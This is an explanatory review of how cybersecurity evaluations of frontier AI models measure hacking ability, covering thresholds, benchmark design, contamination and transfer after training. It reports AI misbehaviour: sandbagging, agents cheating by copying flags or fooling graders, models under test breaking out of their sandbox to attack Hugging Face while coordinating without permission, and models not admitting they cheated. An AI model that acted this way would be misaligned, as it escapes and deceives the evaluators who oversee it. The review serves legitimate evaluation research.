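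In the expert-led tests, the experts supervised and checked the results but could not offer ideas. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the defences in the public release. When asked to adapt its attack to the public release, Astra succeeded after another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it also took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

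Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results. Its 226 challenges use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in widely used products, including a database system. However, it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

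OpenAI's threshold requires exploits in *many hardened* systems. The company's own experts reported success against two, and its outside tester reported none against fully hardened targets. These results may not conflict, because OpenAI may have let Astra work for longer than the tester did, or the two groups may define "hardened" differently. Outsiders can't easily tell, because OpenAI has withheld the names and detailed settings of its targets to protect their users. But if two systems aren't "many", OpenAI rated the model as more dangerous than its most direct evidence showed. That is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument that ratings err towards too little concern were right.

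The OpenAI system card also partly answers the 2025 complaint, most clearly for biology, where it gives four tests for the High level, each with a threshold based on how well experts do.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting questions in virology | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
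| Specialists' unwritten knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests. As a precaution, OpenAI treats it as High, but notes that studies with people in real laboratories might change this. The table shows what would have counted as a lower result and how much depends on the scoring. On the test of unwritten knowledge, Astra is above the threshold only if refusals count as successes, and OpenAI chose this more cautious method.

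For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four other tests. Astra scored below the threshold on all of them, and OpenAI concluded it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. In the same system card, OpenAI describes its evaluations as only a "lower bound on potential capabilities", so the four low scores can't support that conclusion by themselves. OpenAI must also assume that the tests capture real bottlenecks. It gives reasons for this assumption, but it also says that thresholds for three of the four tests were difficult to set, and it based those thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

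The cybersecurity section gives far more detail about the evidence than the reports that drew the complaint in 2025, but it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or what result would have kept Astra at High. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026. Another of OpenAI's unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

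Even with clear thresholds for each skill, combining them is difficult. Duvenaud and his colleagues tried to define danger as certain levels of hacking, planning and manipulating people combined, but found they couldn't defend the result. One approach he preferred was to measure how a model behaves in single interactions, simulate hundreds of thousands of them over a year of use, and work backwards to a threshold.

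### Which way the errors run

The claim that errors run towards too little concern has a mathematical version. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place all dangers on a single scale. A model's true level is *y*ₜ, and the testers' estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level that any of their tests detects. The function *r* describes how well the tests cover each level. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level *y* is then

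P(*ŷ* ≤ *y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *y*ₜ

Suppose the true level is 10 and *r* is 0.5 at every level. The testers' estimate has a 37% chance of being 8 or lower, and on average it is about two levels too low. If the testers have no tests for levels above 7, the average error rises to about five levels. More tests would shrink the error, but the estimate could never be too high.

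This last result follows directly from Bova and colleagues' assumption that a model always fails tests for levels of danger above its own, which rules out false alarms. The assumption is reasonable if a model must have level-8 danger to pass a level-8 test. But if a harmless model could pass by remembering the answer, or because the test was much easier than the real task, the estimate could also be too high. The formula shows how large the error can be if the estimate can only be too low, but it can't show that the error runs only in that direction.

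People who think tests exaggerate danger have plenty of examples. Test designers often give a model information an attacker would have to find. In ExploitBench, the model gets the flawed source code, a short description of the bug and the change that fixed it. The targets can also be easier than real ones. When Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine in one of Irregular's challenges, the browser's sandbox, which normally keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer, was switched off. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it. A simulated network may also have nobody watching for intruders.

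Testing skills separately can also hide how hard it is to combine them. If an attack has five steps and a model succeeds at each one 80% of the time, it completes all five only about 33% of the time, assuming the steps are independent and it can't retry. On Irregular's smaller, single-skill challenges, Astra averaged 100% at both exploiting flaws and simulated network attacks, but only 52% at evasion, which was almost no improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two scores alone would overstate its usefulness to an attacker who has to stay hidden.

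The Frontier Model Forum notes that a well-run study of biological misuse removes difficulties that a real attacker would face, such as getting into a laboratory, obtaining materials and knowing what to aim for. Duvenaud adds that a task can be trivial or impossible depending on how the tester sets it up. For example, misleading someone who doesn't care about the answer is easy and misleading an expert may be very hard, but it isn't clear which person resembles the victim of a real attack.

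Finally, testers often make scoring choices that raise scores. They switch off safeguards and count a task as solved if any one of several attempts works. In its biology tests, OpenAI also counts refusals as successes. These choices make sense for testers who don't want to miss anything, but anyone who uses the resulting scores to forecast what ordinary users will do with the released model will expect too much harm.

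Those who think tests understate danger reply that attackers can often overcome the obstacles. In OpenAI's test, Astra's first attack on the browser worked only against a weakened version, so a critic could have dismissed it as unrealistic. Half a day later, the model had broken into the real one. Many real targets also aren't fully hardened. Irregular found no successes against fully hardened targets, but still judged that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

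People who make this argument can also point to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging can only make test results understate a model's ability, because a model can't deliberately do better than it is able to. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without being caught when told to, though this doesn't show that it does so unprompted.

Developers sometimes give a different reason for caution: missing a dangerous capability is worse than doing some unnecessary testing. This is a good reason to set thresholds low, but it isn't evidence about whether tests miss dangerous capabilities more often than they raise false alarms. A developer could accept it and still think that its tests exaggerate the danger.

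A test can also overstate some risks while understating others. Irregular's browser result overstates what Astra could do to an ordinary browser with that flaw alone, while an attacker with more time or better tools might solve some of the 140 challenges that Astra failed. These errors don't cancel out, because overestimating the threat to browsers doesn't protect a database if the threat to it was underestimated.

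## Whether solving one challenge shows the skill behind it

The argument that tests understate danger assumes that a model's skills extend beyond the tasks it has solved. This is easiest to check within a family of tasks that look different but share the same solution. If a model solves a challenge but fails when somebody renames the variables, we have little reason to expect it to solve other challenges of the same type. Even a success may mislead, because a model can sometimes capture the flag without using the skill the tester meant to measure.

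### One challenge in 24 versions

Honarvar and colleagues, mostly from Imperial College London and AISI, tested models on the families they had built with Evolve-CTF. They ran 13 model configurations five times on every version of their 16 Python challenges, for a total of almost 25,000 runs. The configurations came from nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Four of the nine ran both with default settings and with extra reasoning. In each run, a model could use up to 200,000 tokens and submit up to three answers.

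| Version of the challenge | What it tests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Starting point for comparison | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | Reliance on helpful names | 97.3% |
| Added comments | Distraction by irrelevant text | 97.0% |
| Added conditions and error handlers | Following the program's real path | 95.1% |
| Added functions that do nothing useful | Finding the parts that matter | 94.3% |
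| Added loops that never run | Recognising dead code | 88.5% |
| All four kinds of insertion together | Coping with several distractions at once | 64.0% |
| All four, plus new names | The same, without helpful names | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation tool, alone or after other changes (12 versions) | Undoing a disguise before reading the code | 22.9% to 28.8% |

Renaming made almost no difference. Replacing a function name like "encrypt" with a random string in several languages removes a clue to the function's purpose, so the models must have been working out what the code did from the code itself. Single insertions also did little harm, although some were hard to recognise as irrelevant. For example, Evolve-CTF can put a loop behind a complicated condition that is always false, and a model has to analyse the condition to be sure that the loop never runs.

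Combining the insertions lowered the success rate much more. Based on the separate results, the rate would have been about 82% if the four effects were independent, but it was 64%. Length can't explain much of the gap, because Evolve-CTF inserts less of each kind when it combines them, so the program stays about as long as with a single kind. The models had to search more to find the relevant lines, making 8,776 tool calls on the combined versions compared with 4,440 on the originals. Many of the extra calls were keyword searches.

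Extra reasoning had little effect. It helped GPT-5.1 somewhat, slightly hurt Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3 Max, and made almost no difference to Kimi K2.

Language models are often much more sensitive than this to superficial changes. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) cites a study in which prompt formatting alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. In other studies, new names and numbers in mathematics problems lowered performance by up to 10%. In the paper's own experiments, coding agents were sensitive to the structure of the surrounding code, and the ranking of models by robustness could change when the same models ran in a different scaffold. Honarvar and colleagues used only one type of scaffold, so their results may partly reflect how well each model worked with it.

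### Easy challenges and small budgets

The 98% success rate on the original challenges mostly reflects how Honarvar and colleagues selected them. They wanted challenges that models could already solve, because making an unsolved challenge harder would teach them little. They started with 18 challenges from Cybench and 20 from the easier InterCode set, and tested them on four earlier models. Only two of the Cybench challenges were reliably solvable within 200,000 tokens, compared with 19 from InterCode. They then dropped five InterCode challenges for technical reasons, which left 16 challenges, 14 of them from InterCode.

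Three of these are very easy because the player only has to run a script, in one case after typing in a password. The models solved nearly every version of these three, often without trying to undo the disguise, since they could run the program without understanding it. Ten others mainly involve changing a few lines of the program or working out a value from it, and only the remaining three require the player to write decryption code.

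The three run-the-script challenges also make the models' results on disguised code look better than they otherwise would. If the models solved all three every time, these challenges added almost 19 percentage points to every success rate in the table. On the other 13 challenges, the success rate would then be only about 5% to 12% with the obfuscation tool and about 45% for the combined insertions with new names, compared with 97% or 98% for the originals.

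So the study is good evidence that a model that can read a short Python program can still read it after the names are changed. It is much weaker evidence about hacking, because few of the challenges require much hacking. A model might understand a disguised password check and still be unable to exploit a memory error.

The token limit makes the low scores harder to interpret. Of the failures, 97.9% came from running out of tokens, 1.1% from submitting three wrong answers and 1% from a limit on messages. Honarvar and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes make models work harder but don't usually lead them to wrong conclusions. In one transcript that supports this reading, DeepSeek V3.2 quickly recognised that a disguised version of Primary Knowledge was compressed, but made a syntax error in its script for unpacking it. By the time it wrote a correct script, it had too few tokens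 left to finish. In another run on the same challenge, its script worked the first time and it solved the rest fairly easily.

A failure like that reflects the token budget more than the model's skill. With a few hundred thousand more tokens, an attacker would probably have got the flag. But a model with no workable approach would also run out of tokens. Flags usually have a recognisable format, so a model can generally detect that it hasn't found one, and it may keep searching until the budget is gone. The small number of wrong answers therefore doesn't show that most failed runs were close to success.

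Repeating the experiment with a larger budget would help separate the two explanations. Honarvar and colleagues would like to see this done, but it would be expensive. They expect that some failed runs would then succeed, while the combined and disguised versions would still take more effort. This seems right, but an estimate of danger depends heavily on whether disguising the code makes an attack impossible or only more expensive.

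A family test also can't rule out memorisation. The changes preserve what the program does, so a model that had learnt the flag from a published solution could submit it for any of the 24 versions. The very low scores on disguised code suggest this was rare, at least when the models didn't recognise the challenge. A model could also have memorised the method for a well-known puzzle and applied it after the names changed. It would then really be able to solve the family, but not necessarily anything else.

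### Remembered and looked-up answers

One way to check for memorisation is to use challenges that have no published solutions yet. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) entered AI agents built on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in five live competitions. To avoid disrupting the contests, it presented all the agents as a single team and submitted only the first correct flag for each challenge. The agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of those in NYU CTF Bench, a collection from competitions held between 2017 and 2023.

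The gap fits the idea that models remember old challenges, but the live contests may have been harder. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on only the old challenges. They told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the particular challenge and to rely on their own reasoning. The number of solutions fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is also weak evidence, because a difference of 14 could easily be chance if the two sets of runs are independent, and the instruction might also make a model use less of the general knowledge it needs.

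Looking up the answer during the test leaves clearer traces. When Lee and colleagues gave one of their agents a web search tool, its success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 71 cases of cheating in its records. The agent tried to copy a flag directly in 63 of them and used a published solution in the other eight. Some of the increase may be legitimate, because human players also search the web for information about a type of flaw. But this agent's score would be a poor guide to what it could do against a target that nobody had written about.

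Government testers have found the same behaviour at much lower rates. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the tester implemented it. They searched CAISI's old records with an AI tool and checked the successful cases by hand. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a set of tasks about known vulnerabilities in real software.

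The two benchmarks were vulnerable to different kinds of cheating. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 got the answer online and one in which o3 did, but none for the older or weaker models it checked. Models also often tried to guess the flags, but never succeeded. Flags are hard to guess, so a correct one at least shows that the model found it rather than guessed it. On CVE-Bench, several models produced the server effect that the grader checked for without using the intended vulnerability.

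### How six models got 1,056 flags

Finding out how an agent got a flag requires reading the record of its run. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) read the records of 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 240 challenges came from Cybench, InterCode and two other collections. Each attempt could cost up to $3 in model fees.

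Their auditing tool, CTF-Abacus, puts a run's commands and responses in order, then looks for the first step that attacks the target and the first appearance of the flag. If the flag comes from the target after an attack, the run counts as a genuine solution. If it comes from the target without a visible attack, the model may have found it in a file. If it first appears in the model's reasoning, human reviewers decide whether the model worked it out, remembered it or guessed it.

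Two AI judges from different companies labelled the runs separately, to reduce the risk of a judge favouring models from its own family. Security researchers then rechecked a sample of 92 runs without seeing the labels. They agreed with the label for 93.5% of the genuine solutions and 86.7% of the runs in which CTF-Abacus had found no attack. The labels are fairly reliable, but somewhat less so for the suspicious runs, which matter most here.

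| How the model got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack visible in the record | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Visible without an attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Ordinary scoring counts all 1,056 flags equally, which gives the models a success rate of about 76% across 1,388 usable attempts. The rate drops to about 55% if only flags from visible attacks count, or 64% if flags that the models worked out in their reasoning count too. The 64% figure seems fairer. In a cryptography challenge, for example, a model may be able to decrypt a short message without running any code, which is the skill the challenge is meant to test.

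Surprisingly few flags came from memory or the web. Almost nine times as many were visible to the model, although debates about benchmarks focus mostly on contamination. Writing entirely new challenges would prevent memorisation, but a tester could still leave the flag where a model can find it.

The share of flags with neither a visible attack nor a verified derivation ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny, one of the other collections, to 31.0% on Cybench. The Cybench figure is uncomfortable because companies have used that benchmark in safety assessments. However, the Cybench example that Milner and colleagues describe in detail involves a broken test. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target because of a network problem, so it found the organisers' published solution and took the flag from there. In a similar example from InterCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the file it needed, said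 the challenge was well known and produced the flag from memory. Neither model had a chance to attempt the intended solution, so these runs don't show whether either could have solved the challenge that way.

Some apparent shortcuts may also be the intended solution. Counting only visible attacks lowered scores most on InterCode, by an average of 29.8 percentage points. The three challenges in Honarvar and colleagues' study that a player solves by running a script also come from InterCode. Such challenges may contain nothing to attack, and Milner and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine solution to a trivial challenge can look like a shortcut. In those cases, the flag is legitimate but provides almost no evidence of skill.

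Testers can't solve the problem by deleting a few bad challenges. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40.3% had a visible attack in some successful runs but not in others. Only five gave the flag away to all six models. Milner and colleagues also tried a simple automatic check, which looked for suspicious keywords in the command that first revealed the flag, but it picked out genuine solutions (28.2%) about as often as unsupported ones (29.0%). The same command can be a sensible piece of analysis in one run and a lucky discovery in another, depending on what the model did before it.

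The stricter scoring lowered all six models' results by similar amounts, between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points. So the shortcuts mostly inflated all the scores rather than favouring any one model, though the ranking changed somewhat. The original scores overstated what the models demonstrated in these runs, but the models may be able to do more than they demonstrated. A model that sees the flag in a file has no reason to carry out a difficult attack, even if it could.

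### Skill without a flag

Conversely, a model can do much of an attack correctly and still score zero. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this with a benchmark named DeepRed. It has ten challenges, each a complete virtual computer that the model attacks from another virtual computer. In preliminary tests, no model captured the final flag, which requires full control of the machine, so a conventional score would have made them all look equally incapable.

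Al-Kaswan and colleagues instead divided each challenge into checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining initial access to the machine. They took these checkpoints from published solutions and gave credit for reaching each one, whichever tool the model used. Ten models attempted each challenge three times, with up to 60 steps per attempt. The models could search the web, but a filter removed known solutions and direct references to the flag.

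The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. The next four completed between 20% and 22%, and the weakest completed 5%. Models did best on challenges that followed a common pattern, in which the attacker breaks into a website and then gains more control of the machine. They did worse when they had to search widely or deal with something unusual. Average completion ranged from 24.6% on the easiest challenge to 10.1% on the hardest.

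These figures are a poor guide to the strongest models. To keep costs down, the team excluded any model priced above $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. It also used the same scaffold for all ten models, which may have suited some better than others. The step limit probably held back a few runs, since GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 57 of its 60 steps on average. But models made most of their progress in the first 20 steps. After that, they tended to repeat failed commands, start again or look for the flag without first getting the access they needed, so more steps alone might not have helped them much.

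Partial credit gives a tester more information than a row of zeros, but a model that completes 35% of the checkpoints does not necessarily have a 35% chance of completing the attack. The early steps may be easy and the last one impossible for it. Checkpoints also assume a particular route, so a model that found a different way in could lose credit for real progress. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no such cases when they checked runs by hand.

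Grading the checkpoints is also difficult. Human graders agreed closely with one another, but at first they needed several hours per run. The team therefore had one AI model summarise the record of each run and another grade the summary. The best pair of models agreed well with the human graders. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance whichever model did the grading, probably because the summaries lost or distorted the technical evidence. Comparing partial scores from two studies therefore requires knowing which people or models did the grading.

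### When models leave the test

The break-in at Hugging Face was a far more serious shortcut. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left their isolated test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and were looking for solutions to the tasks in ExploitGym. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, as testers often do, but nobody had told the models to attack another company.

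Many of the tasks behind this behaviour may have had no proper solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that none of the company's models had answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another during the incident. The models had found a way to communicate without permission, so runs that should have been independent were sharing work.

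Most of the copies involved had already obtained a correct flag by cheating. They kept going because ExploitGym's published rules also require a model to use the intended vulnerability. But OpenAI's internal grader didn't check how a model got the flag, so the extra effort couldn't have improved their scores.

A model that cheated in this way could therefore pass a task without showing that it could exploit the vulnerability in question. Yet breaking into a real company's systems takes considerable hacking skill, arguably more than many of the tasks require. The score would overstate the ability the task was supposed to measure and would not reflect the more alarming ability to break into real systems. A model that broke out of the test but never found the flag would score zero, even though its record would contain stronger evidence of danger than most successful runs.

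The OpenAI case is extreme, but models often try to get around the rules. In one of Al-Kaswan and colleagues' runs, the target machine shut down and the agent began probing other systems on the local network until the researchers stopped it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more often, which AISI thinks is because the details of a model's training matter as well as its ability.

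An attempt to cheat only inflates a score if it works and nobody notices. AISI reads the records behind its published capability results by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected those results. Asking the models is a poor substitute, because they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Checking takes time that testers may not have before a release, and it can't always make a result reliable. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

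## Held-out classes and transfer after training

The record of a run can show that a model carried out a real attack, but not whether it could carry out a kind of attack it had never practised. Testing that requires a held-out class, which is a class of problems the developer keeps out of the model's training so that success on it is evidence of generalization. In a related design, the transfer test, researchers train a model on some tasks, then measure whether it improves on different ones.

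### The original held-out clusters

The design comes from research on ordinary language tasks. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) asked whether training a model to follow written instructions for some kinds of task would help it with other kinds. They sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another). For each cluster they tested, they trained a separate copy of the model on other clusters, leaving that one out. They named the trained model FLAN.

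Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from the same cluster, whereas some earlier researchers had required only that the model not train on that particular dataset. They also excluded closely related datasets from training. When they tested inference, for example, they left out paraphrase datasets too, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so similar to judging whether one follows from the other.

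The training helped with most of the held-out clusters. FLAN beat GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in the prompt. Its average score on three held-out clusters also rose as the researchers added more clusters of training tasks, and it was still rising when they had none left to add.

However, models with 8 billion or fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got worse at held-out tasks after the same training, while models with 68 billion and 137 billion got better. A transfer test on a small model may therefore be a poor guide to a large one. When Wei and colleagues removed the written instructions from the training data, performance on held-out clusters was much lower. FLAN had partly learnt to follow instructions, which helps with almost any task, rather than anything specific to inference or translation.

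Wei and colleagues held out the clusters only from the last stage of training. Before that, the model had been trained on a huge collection of text, about 10% of it not in English, so it had already processed text in other languages before its first translation test.

To repeat the design for hacking, a developer would have to choose a class, such as flaws in login pages, find every example of it in the training data, and decide which related material to remove as well. It would then train one model on the remaining data and, for comparison, another on all of it. FLAN's extra training took about 60 hours per copy. Repeating a frontier model's whole training for each class would take far longer, and people discuss login flaws in so many places online that the developer would probably miss some examples.

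### Four kinds of unfamiliar task

Most testers use something cheaper. The table compares three common substitutes with a class that the developer has really withheld.

| Design | What it rules out | What may still be familiar to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks newer than the training data | Remembering the answer | The type of flaw, and often the program |
| Private tasks | Remembering or looking up a published solution | Similar tasks that somebody did publish |
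| Freshly generated tasks | Remembering the answer | The method, if the generator makes variants of a known task |
| A whole class withheld from training | Practice on that kind of task | Related skills, and anything the developer failed to remove |

New, private and generated tasks can show that a model solves unseen problems within a class. The only direct test of whether skill carries over to a new class is to leave that class out of training and then test the model on it. Outsiders can't verify that this was done for frontier models, because developers keep their training data secret.

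CyScenarioBench is Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Irregular wrote all the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. But it based them on real incidents, which a model may well have read about. Outsiders also can't judge how closely the tasks resemble published ones, because they can't see them.

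The disguised programs that Honarvar and colleagues made with Evolve-CTF are freshly generated tasks, but they test generalization only within a family.

### Flaws from before and after the cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEC-bench*, used this date to check for memorisation. Their benchmark contains 200 known vulnerabilities in real C and C++ programs. Depending on the task, a model has to write an input that triggers the flaw or repair it. For the memorisation check, they randomly chose 15 flaws from before the cutoff and 15 from after it. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku because both models' training data ended in 2023, which left plenty of later flaws.

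| Task | Model | Solved, before cutoff | Solved, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger the flaw | GPT-4o | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Trigger the flaw | Claude 3 Haiku | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Repair the flaw | GPT-4o | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Repair the flaw | Claude 3 Haiku | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between the older and newer flaws (*p* = 0.27), and so no sign that memorisation helped. But the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. GPT-4o repaired five of the older flaws. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small groups, the drop would have been significant only if GPT-4o had repaired none of the newer ones. The triggering tasks, which are closer to an attack, are even less informative because the models almost always failed them.

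The newer flaws also weren't very different from the older ones. SEC-bench includes only flaws that automatic memory checkers can detect, and 132 of the 200 come from five programs. A model could easily be tested on a new flaw in a program whose earlier flaws were in its training data. Even a perfect score on the newer flaws would therefore be evidence only of generalization within a class.

The same design gave a clearer result with stronger models. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested several of Anthropic's models on 12 vulnerable smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). The exploits became public in 2026, after every tested model's knowledge cutoff. Mythos Preview, with eight attempts at each contract, was the only model to exploit all 12.

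The model can't have done this by memorizing published accounts of the attacks. But these contracts were all known to be exploitable because thieves had already stolen from them, so the result doesn't show how often the model would succeed against a contract chosen at random.

Newer tasks also go out of date quickly. Opus 5's knowledge cutoff is May 2026, so its training data may include descriptions of the same 12 attacks. A fair comparison with Mythos Preview would require a new set.

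### Training on cryptography alone

Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) came closer to testing transfer between classes in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, only on cryptography challenges and then tested it on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from six categories.

The training challenges came from Random-Crypto, a program the researchers wrote to produce unlimited variations on 50 types of cryptography puzzle. For each challenge, the program picks a type, chooses fresh keys and encrypts a random flag. In one of the simplest types, it shifts each letter of the flag along the alphabet by a random distance. The researchers generated 5,000 challenges for training and set aside another 50, which they checked by hand, for testing. They trained the model only on easy challenges.

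The three training setups differed in whether the model got hints. The table gives the share of tasks that each trained model solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), with the reported change in brackets.

| Test | Hints throughout | No hints | Hints at first, then none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-Crypto, easy challenges | 0.90 (+0.80) | 0.88 (+0.78) | 0.90 (+0.80) |
| picoCTF, six categories | 0.18 (+0.11) | 0.08 (+0.01) | 0.18 (+0.11) |
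| Multiple-choice cryptography questions | 0.04 (0.00) | 0.03 (−0.01) | 0.19 (+0.15) |

After training, the model's score on easy cryptography challenges it had never seen rose from 0.10 to about 0.90. These challenges belong to the same 50 types as the training challenges, and a shift cipher with a new key is still the same type of task. The gain is therefore probably mostly success within types rather than transfer to new types. The trained models were also unreliable, solving only 14% to 24% of the challenges in at least five of the eight attempts.

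The starting score is also uncertain. Muzsai and colleagues give it as 0.35 in the text of their paper but 0.10 in the table. The lower figure matches the untrained model's score on all 50 test challenges, including the medium and hard ones, so the table may compare a mixed set before training with an easy set after it. If 0.35 is correct, the gain is about 0.55 rather than 0.80, which is still large.

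The results on picoCTF, an educational competition, matter more for transfer. Its challenges cover general skills, cryptography, web security, forensics, binary exploitation and reverse engineering. Two of the setups raised the model's score by 0.11, or about 13 more challenges out of 120, while the model trained without hints barely improved. The figures conflict here too. The text gives a starting score of 0.10, but the table implies 0.07.

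The researchers don't break the results down by category, so all 13 extra challenges could be cryptography challenges. If they were about web security or forensics instead, they would be evidence that practice in cryptography helps with other classes.

The agent also couldn't properly handle the files that came with 95 of the 120 challenges, such as images, compiled programs and recorded network traffic. The other 25 make up 21% of the set, so a score of 0.18 may be near the highest this agent could achieve, whatever it had learnt. The result neither establishes transfer between classes nor gives a good reason to think it is weak.

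Muzsai and colleagues think the model mainly learnt to use its tools and to work through problems step by step. Early in training, it often wrote a working program and then made up a flag instead of running the program. The share of its programs that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly near the start of training. Running programs and using their output helps with any challenge, so learning to do this could explain some of the improvement outside cryptography. FLAN similarly learnt a general habit, following instructions, that carried over to tasks it had not practised.

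Better tool use probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. The model's success rate on cryptography kept rising throughout training, long after it had made most of its progress in running code, so it probably learnt something about the ciphers as well. And if tool use alone explained the gains on picoCTF, we would expect the model trained without hints to have gained about as much as the others, since it had just as much practice with the tools.

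The multiple-choice scores are hard to interpret as a measure of cryptographic knowledge. Each question offers between four and eight answers. If exactly one is correct, a model guessing at random would be right at least once in eight attempts on about 66% of the eight-answer questions and 90% of the four-answer ones. The best trained model scored 19%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its gain of 0.15 may therefore reflect better handling of the format more than better cryptography.

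If practice with tools did raise scores on tasks the model had not practised, then its original scores were low partly because it was clumsy with the tools. A tester who took those scores as a measure of the model's knowledge would have underestimated it.

### Training on every category

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, found clearer gains on tests that other people had built. They turned 658 old CTF challenges into working exercises and collected 486 successful runs by AI models on 274 of them. They then trained open Qwen3 models of three sizes on these runs. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, improved on all three benchmarks.

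| Benchmark | Challenges | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode CTF | 91 | 65.9% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Cybench | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| All three together | 323 | 22.0% | 31.9% |

The overall gain was 9.9 percentage points for this model and 5.6 points for each of the two smaller ones. The Cybench result equals five more solved challenges.

The training set has the same six categories as Cybench, and all six also appear in the other two benchmarks, so the models had practised every kind of challenge on which Zhuo and colleagues tested them. Their improvement shows transfer between benchmarks, not between classes. It is still useful evidence, because the benchmarks range from high-school to professional level and a model that had only memorised its training challenges wouldn't have improved.

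However, some of the training and test challenges may have been similar. Zhuo and colleagues removed challenges that also appeared in the benchmarks, but their training set still lists at least 13 from the 2017 edition of CSAW, a competition for students. NYU CTF Bench takes all its challenges from CSAW, including the 2017 edition. People who write challenges for the same competition probably reuse ideas and styles, which would make the benchmark easier for a model trained on other CSAW challenges.

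The uneven mix of training challenges could have provided a rough test of transfer between classes. Of the 274 solved challenges, 141 were about cryptography and only eight about web security. If the models had improved as much on web challenges as on cryptography, this would suggest that practice in cryptography helped with web security. But Zhuo and colleagues report the gains by benchmark, not by category. A stricter experiment would follow FLAN by leaving web challenges out of the training set and then testing on them.

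Zhuo and colleagues also say that conventional training in programming transfers poorly to security tasks. Other results from 2025 seemed to support this. In SEC-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired at most 34% of the vulnerabilities, although it resolved more than 60% of the tasks in a well-known test of ordinary software repairs. The two tests may differ in difficulty, so this gap isn't a clean measure of transfer, but it made hacking look like a skill that a model would have to learn separately.

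### Where Mythos Preview's skills came from

Anthropic gives nearly the opposite explanation for its 2026 models. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that the company did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit flaws as it does. They call these skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". In their view, the same improvements make a model better at both repairing and exploiting vulnerabilities.

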